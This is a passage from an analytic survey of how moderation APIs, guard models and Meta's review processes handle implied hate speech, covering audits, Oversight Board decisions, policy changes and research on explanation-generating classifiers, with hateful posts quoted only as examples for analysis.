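In an example with invented scores, a service gives the text "gay rights" 0.40, "gay" alone 0.50, "rights" alone 0.05, and a blank text 0.10. Adding "gay" to the blank text raises the score by 0.40, and adding it to "rights" raises it by 0.35, so its contribution is the average, 0.375. By the same calculation, "rights" contributes −0.075. The two contributions add up to 0.30, the difference between the scores for the full text and the blank one.

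SHAP tests combinations of the words in a text, and their number grows so fast with length that Hartmann and colleagues analysed only the services' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain. This still took over a million queries. In harmless texts that the services flagged, words such as "gay", "muslim", "chinese" and "jews" raised the scores. In hateful texts that they missed, pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the scores. The researchers conclude that the services rely heavily on identity terms, and the word swaps support this conclusion. The SHAP results alone are weaker evidence, because nearly every ToxiGen statement concerns a group and the analysis left out the texts that the services got right.

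Some of Google's very high false-alarm rates may come from the audit's choice of categories. Google's service scores topics as well as abuse, and the audit's list of categories includes religion, health, finance and firearms. In the word lists, "weapon", "mormon", "hindu" and "tax" were among the words that most raised Google's scores on harmless texts. If the highest score sometimes came from a topic category, a harmless statement about Judaism could have counted as flagged simply because it was about religion.

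Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the errors and sorted them by cause. The false alarms included neutral mentions of a group, descriptions of hateful events, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech. The researchers attributed 19% to 28% of the misses to implicit hate, depending on the service. Another 8% to 15% referred to the target in an unfamiliar way, and 4% to 9% contained positive words that seemed to cause the error. One ToxiGen statement ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without naming a race or using a slur.

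For each service, the two readers also disagreed with the "hateful" label on 7% to 12% of the supposed misses and were unsure about another 12% to 18%. So the true miss rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

### What an outside audit can't reach

The audit describes the services as they were in 2024, and most have since changed or will soon be retired. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the text-moderation line that Hartmann and colleagues tested on 27 October 2025 and replaced it with a newer one. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, just before the audit began, and will retire it on 15 March 2027. Amazon's toxicity detection seems safer, since it is not among the three features that AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* closes to new customers. The 2024 figures don't show whether the replacements are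 better or worse at recognising implied bias.

Half the texts in the audit were hateful, a far higher share than on a live site. All the texts were in English, and each was presented on its own. The largest platforms mostly use their own systems, which outsiders usually can't query.

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, a tool on the live-streaming site Twitch that screens chat messages and shows suspicious ones to a moderator. The researchers opened channels that nobody else could see and had bots post more than 107,000 comments there. Twitch kept banning the bots, and the team went through 30 developer accounts.

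At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments overall, but only 7% of those from ToxiGen and 6% of those from *Latent Hatred*. It passed at least 97% of the harmless comments from each of these two sources. To find out why it missed so many hateful comments, the researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 offensive posts that AutoMod had missed, and it then blocked all of them. Blocking them was correct, since the slurs had turned implied insults into open abuse, but the result suggests that AutoMod was mainly detecting slurs.

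The researchers also gave GPT-4o 20 sensitive phrases and had it use them in harmless sentences, such as educational or empowering ones. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's rules allow sensitive words when the speaker clearly means to empower. The phrases came from offensive posts, so these rates don't apply to ordinary chat.

Shukla and colleagues also tested whether AutoMod uses context. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, then blocked the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless ones. They take this to mean that AutoMod ignores the rest of the conversation. It probably does, but the harmless messages were unrelated to the hateful ones and would not have helped a human moderator either. A better test would post the boss's offer to drop the coding test before the engineer's remark about standards, and check whether the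 remark's score changed.

### Disagreement between systems

Switching moderation services may change what people are allowed to post. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. The systems were the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective API, and four general-purpose language models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Most of the sentences combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, and many ended with a call to exclude or harm the group.

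The average score for these hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. Scores varied less between systems for sentences targeting sexual orientation, race and gender than for those targeting education, social class or special interests. For sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's service averaged 0.42 and Mistral's 0.94.

Different systems don't score on a common scale, so a lower score doesn't always mean a more lenient decision. Fasching and Lelkes estimated from the results that OpenAI's service flags a text at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63. The general language models had no fixed threshold. Mistral Large labeled sentences about Christians as hate from a score of about 0.4 and sentences about Asians from about 0.5, so the same score could lead to different decisions.

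The services' scores differed most for praise. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false alarms. That is debatable, because praising the Klan may convey approval of what it stands for. *Latent Hatred* classifies praise of hate groups as implicit hate, which would make OpenAI's low score the mistake.

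The study also uses "implicit hate speech" for sentences that call a group by a slur and then say its members are great people. A slur is explicit, so this part of the study provides little evidence about statements like the hiring sentence. None of the templates tested an unstated stereotype. Still, if these systems give conflicting results for openly hostile sentences, they will probably do so for polite ones too.

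Guard models also disagree with each other. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models on about 308,000 sentences from the web, along with four filters that remove unwanted text from language models' training data. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.60). Llama Guard 3 agreed much less with either of them (0.34 and 0.30), probably because Meta's list of hazards gives more weight to privacy and intellectual property.

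The guard models also flagged sentences about some groups more often than others. Among sentences that at least one of the filters had already flagged, Llama Guard flagged 38% of those mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 30% and 19%. Llama Guard flagged 96% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, but a blocklist of sexual terms flagged 99% of the same sentences, so many of them were probably pornographic or advertised sex work. These rates don't show whether the model reacted to the group or to what the sentence said about it.

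Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91% of those that the guard models flagged. The 91% is not a false-alarm rate, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences for the systems' disagreement on them, and asked the students whether to remove each text from training data. Keeping a text there may do less harm than showing it to the people it targets.

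One sentence in the sample resembles soft hate speech. It accuses the Democratic Party of using asylum as a pretext to bring in foreigners as voters. All three guard models flagged it, but none of the filters did. One student objected that removing it would mean losing a political point of view. The flag alone doesn't show whether the guard models recognised the implied hostility to asylum seekers or only reacted to a heated political topic.

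### The closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw is closing Perspective on 31 December 2026, citing advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It stopped accepting new users after February 2026 and is not helping existing ones move to another service.

Without Perspective API, researchers lose a common measuring tool as well as a subject for audits. *Bye Bye Perspective API*, by Hartmann and colleagues, reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 83 compared it with other classifiers and 18 criticised it. The other 140 used its scores as a measure, 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data for language models, and 61 to test language model output. Any implied bias that Perspective missed was therefore missing from those 140 papers' results too.

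Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving each version a number. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used a newer version to rescore a well-known collection of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a published ranking, although the models had not changed. Nobody will be able to repeat such a check after the closure.

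Some researchers used Perspective both to label training data and to grade the models trained on those labels. Suppose Perspective gives the hiring sentence a low toxicity score. A model trained on that label will pass the sentence, and the grading will count this as correct. A model that correctly flagged the sentence would lose points. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this loop hid Perspective's errors and rewarded other systems for copying them.

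Hartmann and colleagues find no ready replacement for Perspective. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects the same idea of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its service without changing the name. With a guard model, whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as harmful, and researchers rarely keep a record of each version. Hartmann and colleagues want a tool that researchers own, with numbered versions and published training labels. It would be able to consider the surrounding conversation, and its scores would show how much people disagree. They leave open who would pay for it. They also note that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that its closed competitors may be no better.

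Researchers have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Others can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but not on newly written ones, such as a new variant of the hiring sentence.

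## Case decisions on implied attacks, and what platform rules cover

Outsiders can't query the systems that moderate Facebook and Instagram, but the Oversight Board's published decisions describe how those systems handled particular posts. Meta, which owns both platforms, set up the Board in 2020 to hear appeals. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but not its wider recommendations. The Board questions Meta in writing and publishes much of what it learns, including who reported a post, what the software did with the reports and why reviewers left the post up.

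These cases can show how a moderation system fails but not how often, because they are not a random sample. Somebody had to notice each post, report it, appeal to Meta without success and then appeal to the Oversight Board, which takes only a few of the cases that reach it. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board says it chose 11 cases decided in April 2025 because they raise significant free-expression issues and "probe the boundaries" of Meta's policies.

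### The curtains

In April 2023, a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a striped curtain in blue, pink and white, the colours of the transgender flag. The Polish text on it read "New technology. Curtains that hang themselves", with the words "spring cleaning" and a heart above. The user's profile included the line "I am a transphobe".

The post contains no slur and never mentions transgender people. A reader has to recognise the flag, see the pun on hanging, and know that transgender people have a high risk of suicide. Read that way, "spring cleaning" expresses approval of their deaths. Linguists told the Board that the Polish phrase can also mean getting rid of unwanted people. Other experts found no sign that curtains were an established code for transgender people, so a list of known dogwhistles would not have helped detect the post.

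The Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people*, its decision of January 2024, gives this sequence of events.

1. In April and May 2023, 11 users reported the post 12 times.
2. Meta's software closed 10 of the reports without sending them to a person. The first hate speech report had low scores for severity and virality (how many views a post has). The software then treated later hate speech reports as duplicates.
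3. The other two reports, both under the rules on suicide and self-injury, went to human reviewers. Both reviewers left the post up.
4. Three users appealed. A reviewer considered one appeal, again under the suicide rules, and upheld the decision. The software closed the two hate speech appeals.
5. One user appealed to the Board. Once the Board had selected the case, Meta decided that the post broke its rules on both hate speech and suicide, and removed it. In August 2023 it disabled the account, which had several earlier violations.

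Human reviewers looked at the post three times, but never in response to a hate speech report. The Board overturned Meta's original decision because it found that the post supported the death of a protected group by suicide. In its view, the rules already prohibited this, and the main problem was enforcement.

### Where the system failed

The severity score, the part of this process most like a toxicity classifier, was low for a post that Meta later placed in its most serious category of hate speech. The Board doesn't explain how the software calculated the score, but a model that relied on hostile words would have found very few in the post. The low virality score seems fair, since the post had fewer than 50 reactions.

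This one low score then determined how the review queue handled every later hate speech report. The Board accepted that a platform of this size needs to group duplicate reports, but pointed out that this makes it more important to get the first decision right. The post received twelve reports, which is a lot given how few people reacted to it, and the Board counted this mismatch among five warning signs that Meta had missed. The others were the two phrases, the user's profile, and the number of reports and appeals.

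The reviewers saw the picture and still allowed it. Their queue concerned suicide, but Meta said they had the training and tools to act on other violations too. Meta also told the Board that their decisions matched "a strict application of our internal guidelines". Under those guidelines, an attack on a flag alone is an attack on a concept, which Meta allows. Meta later reasoned that concepts cannot hang themselves, so the user must have meant people.

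The public rule covered the post, but the unpublished guidance made it hard for reviewers to apply that rule. The Board recommended that Meta tell reviewers to treat a gender-identity flag as representing the people it stands for. It also wanted the suicide policy to state that the ban covers attacks on groups. In Meta's *Polish Post Targeting Trans People*, last updated in March 2024, the company agreed to spell out the ban on calls for a group's suicide, but in its hate speech policy. It promised only to consider the change on flags, because treating a flag as a group of people without other clues could cause reviewers to remove legitimate speech.

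A better classifier alone would probably not have gotten the post removed. A higher severity score would have sent it to a reviewer with the same guidance, unless the classifier's confidence had been high enough for automatic deletion.

### What Meta's rules cover

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy prohibits direct attacks on people because of characteristics such as race, religion, sex or gender identity. It has two tiers of severity and protects migrants only under the more severe one, Tier 1.

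The policy bans "harmful stereotypes", but Meta defines these narrowly as dehumanising comparisons that people have historically used to attack, intimidate or exclude a group. Its examples include blackface, Holocaust denial and the claim that Jewish people control financial, political or media institutions. The idea that women are less qualified is a stereotype in the ordinary sense but not a dehumanising comparison.

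A post can break this rule without repeating Meta's examples word for word. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026) concerns a caption that accused Jewish people of blackmailing politicians and media figures. Meta first left the post up and, according to the Oversight Board, recognised the harmful stereotype only after the Board drew its attention to the case.

The introduction to Meta's *Community Standards* allows the company to remove "ambiguous or implicit language" when context makes the violation reasonably clear. This standard is close to the test of reasonable uptake, but it also requires the implied message to break one of Meta's rules.

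On 7 January 2025, Meta renamed its Hate Speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and relaxed several of its rules. The table compares the earlier policy with the current one.

| Claim or statement | Before January 2025 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Men are superior to women | Prohibited | No longer listed, but Meta prohibits unsupported comparisons of inherent intelligence |
| Gay or transgender people are mentally ill | Prohibited | Allowed |
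| Women should not be soldiers, police officers or teachers | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Most migrants are thieves | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Most migrants are rapists | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A protected group should not exist | Prohibited | No longer listed |
| "I am a racist" | Prohibited | No longer listed |

The curtain post would still break the rules, because Meta continues to prohibit calling or hoping for a group's suicide. The user's description of themselves as a transphobe probably would not break them.

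The hiring sentence is a harder case. Under the old policy, a moderator who took it to mean that women are inferior to men could have cited the ban on superiority claims. The closest current rule concerns intelligence, and being less qualified for a job is not the same as being less intelligent. Meta would therefore probably allow the sentence even if a reviewer saw the implication spelled out. A classifier that flagged it would be misapplying the policy, even if it had identified the implication correctly.

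Some of the changes made existing practice public. For example, Meta's internal guidance already allowed calls to exclude people from sports on the basis of gender, and most of the Board welcomed the openness about this. But the Board said the changes as a whole were "announced hastily", with no public information about any earlier assessment of their effects on human rights. It asked Meta to report every six months on how they affected migrants and LGBTQIA+ people. Meta replied in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), a page updated in June 2025, that it had assessed the risks beforehand and would consider whether such reporting was feasible.

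### Reports instead of automatic removal

Meta changed its enforcement at the same time. Before January 2025, its software searched for all kinds of violations and removed them automatically. According to the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), the software can still detect possible hateful conduct, but removal now depends on reports from users or partner organisations. Meta makes exceptions, such as in countries in crisis. It also told the Board that its classifiers prioritise removing only explicit violations, to limit wrongful takedowns. An implied attack will therefore usually stay up unless someone reports it and a reviewer understands it.

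Two posts from May 2025 show how moderation of implied attacks can fail. A Brazilian video used a film scene of two men fighting over a monkey to depict Barcelona and Real Madrid competing for young Brazilian footballers, many of whom are Black. The caption was a monkey emoji. In Ireland, a commenter replied to a video condemning racism by looking forward to "glorious fun" in the street with "all the" monkeys, written as the emoji. Twelve people reported the video and 62 reported the comment.

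Meta's classifiers flagged both posts as possible violations, then rated the Brazilian one harmless and took no action on the Irish one because they could not confirm that it was in English. Meta did not prioritise the reports for human review, and a routing error sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. Human reviewers upheld both decisions on appeal, and Meta removed the posts only after the Board selected them. This time the written policy did cover the posts, since it lists comparisons of Black people to apes as an example of dehumanising speech.

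Meta told the Board that it now uses large language models to get a second opinion on enforcement decisions, mainly on content already flagged for removal. This check can save a harmless post from deletion, but it can't catch an implied attack that the first classifier didn't flag. A news report carried by the US radio station WYSU (2025) says Meta also uses the models to screen out posts it is "highly confident" are harmless, so that reviewers have more time for other posts. If a model wrongly rates a polite insult as harmless with high confidence, a person may never see it.

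The models have since taken over more of the reviewers' work. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta would use fewer outside moderators. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that language models have replaced half of human review requests.

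According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only when it consistently beats existing methods. That is a sensible test, but it depends on the guidance those reviewers follow. If they treat a flag as a concept, a model that agrees with them will also allow the post about the curtains.

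### When the Board disagrees about meaning

Before the European elections of June 2024, a German Facebook page posted an image of a blonde woman holding up her hand. The text told people to stop coming to Germany because the country did not need any more "gang rape specialists". The words "any more" presuppose that some have already come, but the post doesn't give a number.

The number matters because Meta's ban on calling migrants sexual predators covers only attacks on more than half of the group. Reviewers must leave a post up when this is unclear. In the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), Meta found it unclear whether the post meant all, most or some migrants. The Board's majority ordered the post removed, arguing that without a word such as "some" it attacked immigrants in general. The minority replied that the post neither stated nor implied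 that most immigrants were rapists.

Meta's rule doesn't suit stereotypes phrased as generics, such as "immigrants are gang rapists", because these don't specify a number. The majority recommended that Meta prohibit such claims unless the writer clearly means less than half of the group. Meta refused in its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025), because the change could restrict legitimate speech and place "an undue expectation on users to explain their positions".

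In an earlier case, from 2024, a post on the French politician Éric Zemmour's Facebook page stayed up. It contained a clip about population growth, with a caption claiming that there are now four Africans for every European "and Africa colonizes Europe". Zemmour has campaigned on the Great Replacement, the theory that a deliberate plot is replacing white Europeans through migration. The clip didn't mention the theory. Meta's software closed two reports after 48 hours without a review, and a human reviewer rejected an appeal.

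Meta argued that Africa is a continent and not a protected group, much as it had treated the flag as a concept. The Oversight Board criticised this reasoning in *Politician's Comments on Demographic Changes*, but agreed that the clip contained no direct attack. The majority also thought that what Zemmour had said elsewhere did not justify removing the clip. The minority accepted that Meta's rules allowed the clip, but wanted different rules because it spread the more "palatable" parts of a dangerous theory. The majority called Zemmour's figures "only slightly exaggerated", which seems generous, since the United Nations estimates in the same decision give about 1.9 Africans for every European in 2021.

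In *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), the Oversight Board split again, this time over two American videos. One shows a woman confronting a transgender student in a women's bathroom, and the other shows a transgender girl winning a race. The captions describe the two as a male student and a boy "who thinks he's a girl". The minority read this wording, under Meta's old rules, as denying that transgender identities are real, and cited the curtain case as a precedent for recognising indirect hate. The majority found the captions rude but saw no such denial in them, even by inference, and both videos stayed up.

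In September 2026, the Oversight Board ordered the removal of a deepfake as hate speech against refugees (*AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026) quotes the fake politician as welcoming refugees "even if they rape our women". The sentence links refugees with rape and makes their supporters look indifferent to it, even though it sounds like an offer of welcome.

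### Should platforms remove implied attacks?

People who favour removal argue that a deniable attack can do the same harm as an open one. The majority in the German case held that repeatedly portraying migrants as sexual predators spreads fear and helps create the conditions for violence, even if no single post incites it. A platform that waits until violence is imminent will act too late. The majority also held that leaving such posts up can harm free expression, because the people they target may stop taking part in public discussion.

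The minority in the Zemmour case also saw no good reason to treat the Great Replacement theory differently from Holocaust denial. Meta removes Holocaust denial partly because of the harm such material does as it accumulates. The Great Replacement theory has also inspired violence, including the Christchurch shooting in New Zealand, in which 51 Muslims died.

In *Meta's Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass*, Kayyali (2025), a former case officer at the Board, points out that the bathroom and athletics videos came from Libs of TikTok, an influential anti-transgender account. The monitoring group Media Matters had documented at least 48 instances of threats or harassment against people and institutions the account had targeted. This suggests that posts can lead to threats without calling for them, but it doesn't show that removing these two videos would have prevented any. It may be a better argument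 for acting against the account than for banning what the captions imply.

The minority in the German case objected to the idea of cumulative harm, which they considered so elastic that it abandons basic causation, since almost any hostile post could then be partly blamed for violence its author never encouraged. They also argued that voters need to know what candidates and parties think, and that apparent political bias makes moderation less legitimate. The majority in the bathroom and athletics cases doubted that removal reduces prejudice and thought it may push people towards platforms where everyone agrees with them.

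Meta objected that the bathroom caption was ambiguous, since it might question one student's presence or the policy that allowed it. The company told the Board that removing "indirect, implicit, or ambiguous attacks" would interfere with the discussion of ideas. It had also considered a rule on harmful conspiracy theories, but decided that this would remove "a significant amount of political speech". Meta published neither the options it considered nor the evidence, so nobody outside the company can check how much speech would have been removed.

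Removing the Zemmour clip would threaten debate much more than removing the curtains post. People can discuss transgender rights without celebrating suicides, and the Board found no political speech in that post. The clip is about immigration, and to remove it a moderator would have to infer a conspiracy that the speaker left out. If software that processes only the text enforced a rule against such implications, it would also flag people who never meant them, such as the resident who wants better street lighting near the asylum hostel.

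A warning before removal would let the writer choose the wording. Meta introduced notices that tell users a post may break the rules and let them delete it before the company acts. Over 12 weeks in 2023, users who received a notice deleted the post more than 20% of the time. The majority in the German case wanted Meta to explore more such prompts, including some that appear before a user posts. In response to a prompt, the female engineer could add that her boss had offered to drop the coding test, while the manager would have to explain why standards had come up.

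## Experiments in which models state the implied bias

A moderator who sees only a score of 0.35 for the hiring sentence can't tell whether the classifier missed the implication or detected it and rated it as mild. If the classifier also wrote "women are less qualified", the moderator could compare that claim with the sentence and reject it if it didn't follow. Naming the group and the stereotype might also improve the classifier's verdict. Small models flagged far more of SoftHateBench's arguments once they received the unstated premise, but a moderation system has to generate that premise itself.

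An explanation could make a classifier more accurate without showing how it reached its verdict, so the two claims need separate tests.

### One sequence for labels and explanation

Sap and colleagues built an early model of this kind from GPT and GPT-2, OpenAI language models that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. They joined each post and its annotations into a single sequence. The sequence for the hiring sentence would be as follows.

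1. The post itself.
2. Four yes-or-no labels: lewdness (no), offensiveness (yes), intent to offend (no) and group reference (yes).
3. The targeted group: "women".
4. The implied statement: "women are less qualified".
5. A label for whether the writer might belong to the group (yes, because the researchers counted "maybe" as yes).

Training pushed the model to give a high probability to each correct item, given everything before it. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, was

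L = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where wᵢ is item i and N is the number of items. A correct item to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.05 adds 3.0. If the annotators had called a post harmless, the group and statement were blank and added nothing.

In use, the model gets only the post and writes the rest. On the test posts, the GPT-2 version reached an F1 of 78.8 out of 100 for offensiveness. Its precision was 89.8 and its recall was 70.2, so it missed about 30% of the offensive posts. Most of the offensive posts were jokes or fairly open hostility, and the model would probably miss a larger share of sentences like the one about hiring.

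The explanations were weaker. The model usually named the right group but often followed it with a stock stereotype. In one joke, a black student misses the bin with a ball of paper and the teacher calls him a disgrace to his race. The annotators wrote that black people are supposed to be good at basketball. The model wrote "black people are trash", apparently because the post mentions throwing paper into the trash. The model found no bias in another post, whose writer dislikes all-female casts but has never noticed the hundreds of films without any women. Sap and colleagues count this as a failure, though the writer may well be mocking people who complain about all-female casts.

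The order of the sequence matters for both claims because this kind of model can use only what comes earlier. It generates the label "offensive" before it has generated anything about women. The researchers also recomputed the labels after the model had finished writing, so that the explanation could influence them, but results improved only slightly. They compared versions of this model with one another and not with a classifier trained on labels alone, so the F1 of 78.8 doesn't show whether learning to explain helped.

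### Why word overlap is a poor measure

ElSherief and colleagues trained similar models on their implicit hate tweets. They left out the labels, so the models generated the target and the implied statement directly from the tweet. GPT-2 performed best with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts during generation and picks the most probable.

Both teams scored the explanations with BLEU, a machine-translation measure that counts the words and short word sequences a text shares with a human-written reference. Suppose the reference for the hiring sentence is "women are less qualified". Under the version of BLEU that counts single words and pairs, "female applicants can't do the job" would score 0 because it shares no words with the reference. "Women are more qualified" shares three of its four words and one of its three pairs, so it would score √(3/4 × 1/3), or 0.50, although it means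 the opposite. Both teams also used ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, so it too can give a higher score to similar wording than to similar meaning.

The real outputs contain similar cases. For one tweet, GPT-2 wrote "muslims are killers" where an annotator had written "muslims are violent". ElSherief and colleagues therefore think their scores may be too pessimistic. The scores also depend heavily on how researchers use the references. GPT-2's implied statements averaged a BLEU of 58.9 against both annotators' versions and 75.3 against whichever version was closer, but neither figure measures whether the statement follows from the tweet.

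### Writing out the missing steps

Annotators state the implied bias but not the reasoning that connects it to the post, such as the steps from the hiring sentence to "women are less qualified". *HARE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to write this reasoning step by step, then trained smaller models on it.

In the free version, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 only the post. In the guided version, they also gave it the annotators' target and implied statement and asked it to explain how the post leads to them. They kept an explanation only if GPT-3.5's classification matched the dataset's label, and otherwise trained the smaller models on the label alone. The table gives F1 scores for one of those models, Flan-T5 large. The last two columns show its scores after training only on Social Bias Frames.

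| What the model learned to write | Social Bias Frames | Latent Hatred | HateXplain | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 82.8 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| Label, group and annotators' statement | 83.7 | 73.1 | 74.5 | 67.4 |
| Label and free explanation | 86.2 | 74.6 | 78.9 | 75.2 |
| Label and guided explanation | 85.6 | 76.7 | 78.5 | 75.0 |

Across five models and the first two datasets, the annotators' short statements changed F1 by only −1.4 to +1.7 points compared with labels alone, while GPT-3.5's longer explanations raised it by 1.1 to 4.9 points. On the two unfamiliar datasets, the longer explanations raised F1 by 4 to 8 points. However, part of this gain on DynaHate came from flagging more posts of every kind. The published accuracy and F1 imply extra false alarms on about 3% of all posts with guided explanations and 8% with free ones.

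There is little evidence that the explanations themselves are good. GPT-4 graded the explanations for 50 offensive posts that every method had labelled correctly, and gave higher grades to those from the HARE models. But it was instructed to reward depth and detail, which favours step-by-step text, and no people graded them. A model can also label a post correctly but explain it wrongly. One joke says that white people own pets because they can't own people any more. The annotators recorded stereotypes about black people, whereas GPT-3.5's explanation cited a harmful stereotype about white people. Both labelled the joke offensive, so GPT-3.5's explanation would have passed the filter.

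### Adding the speaker and the setting

A HARE model's only input is the post, so it can't distinguish the manager from the female engineer. *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) adds short descriptions of the speaker, the listener and the situation to each statement. "Your English is very good" is a compliment from a language teacher to a student, but may be an insult from a white man to a non-white colleague. The paper's model then writes a seven-part explanation covering the speaker's intent, the target group, the difference in power, the implied bias, the target's emotional reaction, the longer-term effects on the target and the type of offence.

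GPT-3.5 wrote contexts and explanations for about 11,600 ToxiGen statements, producing about 32,600 combinations. In a check of 567 explanations, at least two of three annotators rated 97% as likely. The researchers then trained versions of Flan-T5, called CHARM, on this material. In a sample of 100, all three annotators accepted 75% of the explanations from a model that used context and 67% of those from a model that had never been given any.

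A harder test used statements from a website that collects microaggressions. For each statement, GPT-3.5 wrote one context that made it offensive and another that made it harmless. The researchers kept the 172 statements on which all three annotators agreed about both contexts. The rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| System | Offensive cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
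|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1% | 89% |
| CHARM, 3 billion parameters, no context | 28% | 72% |
| CHARM, 3 billion parameters | 1% | 66% |
| CHARM, 11 billion parameters | 4% | 54% |

Without context, the model receives the same text twice and gives the same answer both times, so its accuracy must be 50%. Context raised this to 67%, and to 71% for the larger model, on statements from a different source. But even the best version flagged more than half of the harmless cases, probably in part because every ToxiGen statement in the training data carried a toxic label. On a real platform, the software could supply the comments above a post but would often not know the writer's race or gender.

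### Background knowledge and routing

Some posts are hard to understand because the reader lacks a fact. ElSherief and colleagues had tried adding entries from Wikidata and ConceptNet, but this didn't help. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) instead had the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash write a short background note about each whole post. They turned the post and the note into separate lists of numbers, joined the lists and trained a small classifier on the result.

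On *Latent Hatred*, this raised macro-F1 from 0.72 to 0.75. ConceptNet reached 0.74 in the same set-up, so most of the gain didn't require a language model. On a collection of misogynous memes, the notes raised macro-F1 from 0.79 to 0.85, but Gemini scored 0.86 when it classified the memes itself. The researchers trained and tested on each collection separately, so the results don't show whether a trained classifier would work on other data.

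The notes also caused new errors. On *Latent Hatred*, the classifier newly flagged 187 harmless posts, about 4% of the test set, and newly missed 158 hateful ones. One of the harmless posts warned people about becoming a "groyper", a follower of an American far-right movement. Gemini's note described the movement's ideology, and the classifier then flagged the warning as hateful. The classifier also missed "Yes kill all Christians", which it had caught without a note, apparently because a long neutral note diluted the post.

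If background helps some posts and harms others, a system could supply it selectively. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, first sorted posts by the information needed to judge them:

- **Shallow** posts, such as "He only got the job because he is black", went to a small, fast classifier.
- **Targeted** posts, such as "Just look at the neighborhood's crime rate since they moved in", went to a classifier that also received an explanation. For English posts, GPT-4 wrote it.
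- **Context-dependent** posts went to a language model that inferred the missing background with the help of a written playbook. During training, a group of language model agents had revised the playbook after each example.

This system had the highest accuracy on all four datasets, two in English and two in Chinese, but the highest F1 on only two. On Social Bias Frames, its accuracy was 82%, compared with 80% for the best rival and 75% for GPT-4 alone. On Latent Hatred, the corresponding figures were 70%, 67% and 64%. HARE did badly in this comparison, but it had only five examples to learn from and normally trains on thousands. No system was trained on one dataset and tested on another.

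Explanations seemed to greatly improve accuracy on targeted posts. When the researchers sent these posts to the fast classifier instead, accuracy fell from 84% to 67% on Social Bias Frames and from 81% to 60% on Latent Hatred. But this change also removed a stage in which the classifier trained on its own guesses about the test posts. A live platform can't train on comments that haven't been posted yet, so the gain there would probably be smaller.

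Routing shallow posts to the fast classifier mainly saved time. The playbook method was more accurate than the classifier on three of the four datasets (for example, 89% against 82% on Social Bias Frames), but it took seconds or longer per post, while the classifier took a few hundredths of a second.

### Reasoning from written rules

In all these methods, the model's standard for what counts as hateful comes from labelled examples or its own general knowledge. *BiasGuard* (Fan, Chen and Liu, 2025) instead gives the model a written specification, with definitions of different kinds of bias and numbered rules for judging them. Under one rule, the model should not flag sentences that reject or criticise a stereotype, such as "These people say that being around Muslims can be stressful, that's ridiculous".

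A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters first trained on step-by-step analyses that a larger model had written based on the rules. The smaller model then wrote several analyses of each text, and further training favoured those that reached the right verdict over those that did not. The training texts came from ToxiGen and RedditBias, and the tests also used three other datasets.

The original model's accuracy averaged 51% over the five datasets. Adding the rules to the prompt raised it to 64%, training on the written analyses to 67%, and the last stage to 76%. GPT-4o, with no extra training, went from 59% to 74% when given the rules. Much of the benefit therefore came from stating the rules, which takes little effort.

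BiasGuard did best on three datasets, including two that it hadn't trained on. On Social Bias Frames, it scored 74%, while the three general models given the same rules in a prompt scored 81% to 94%. The top score is surprisingly high for a dataset whose annotators agreed on offensiveness only 76% of the time, so the sample may contain unusually clear posts.

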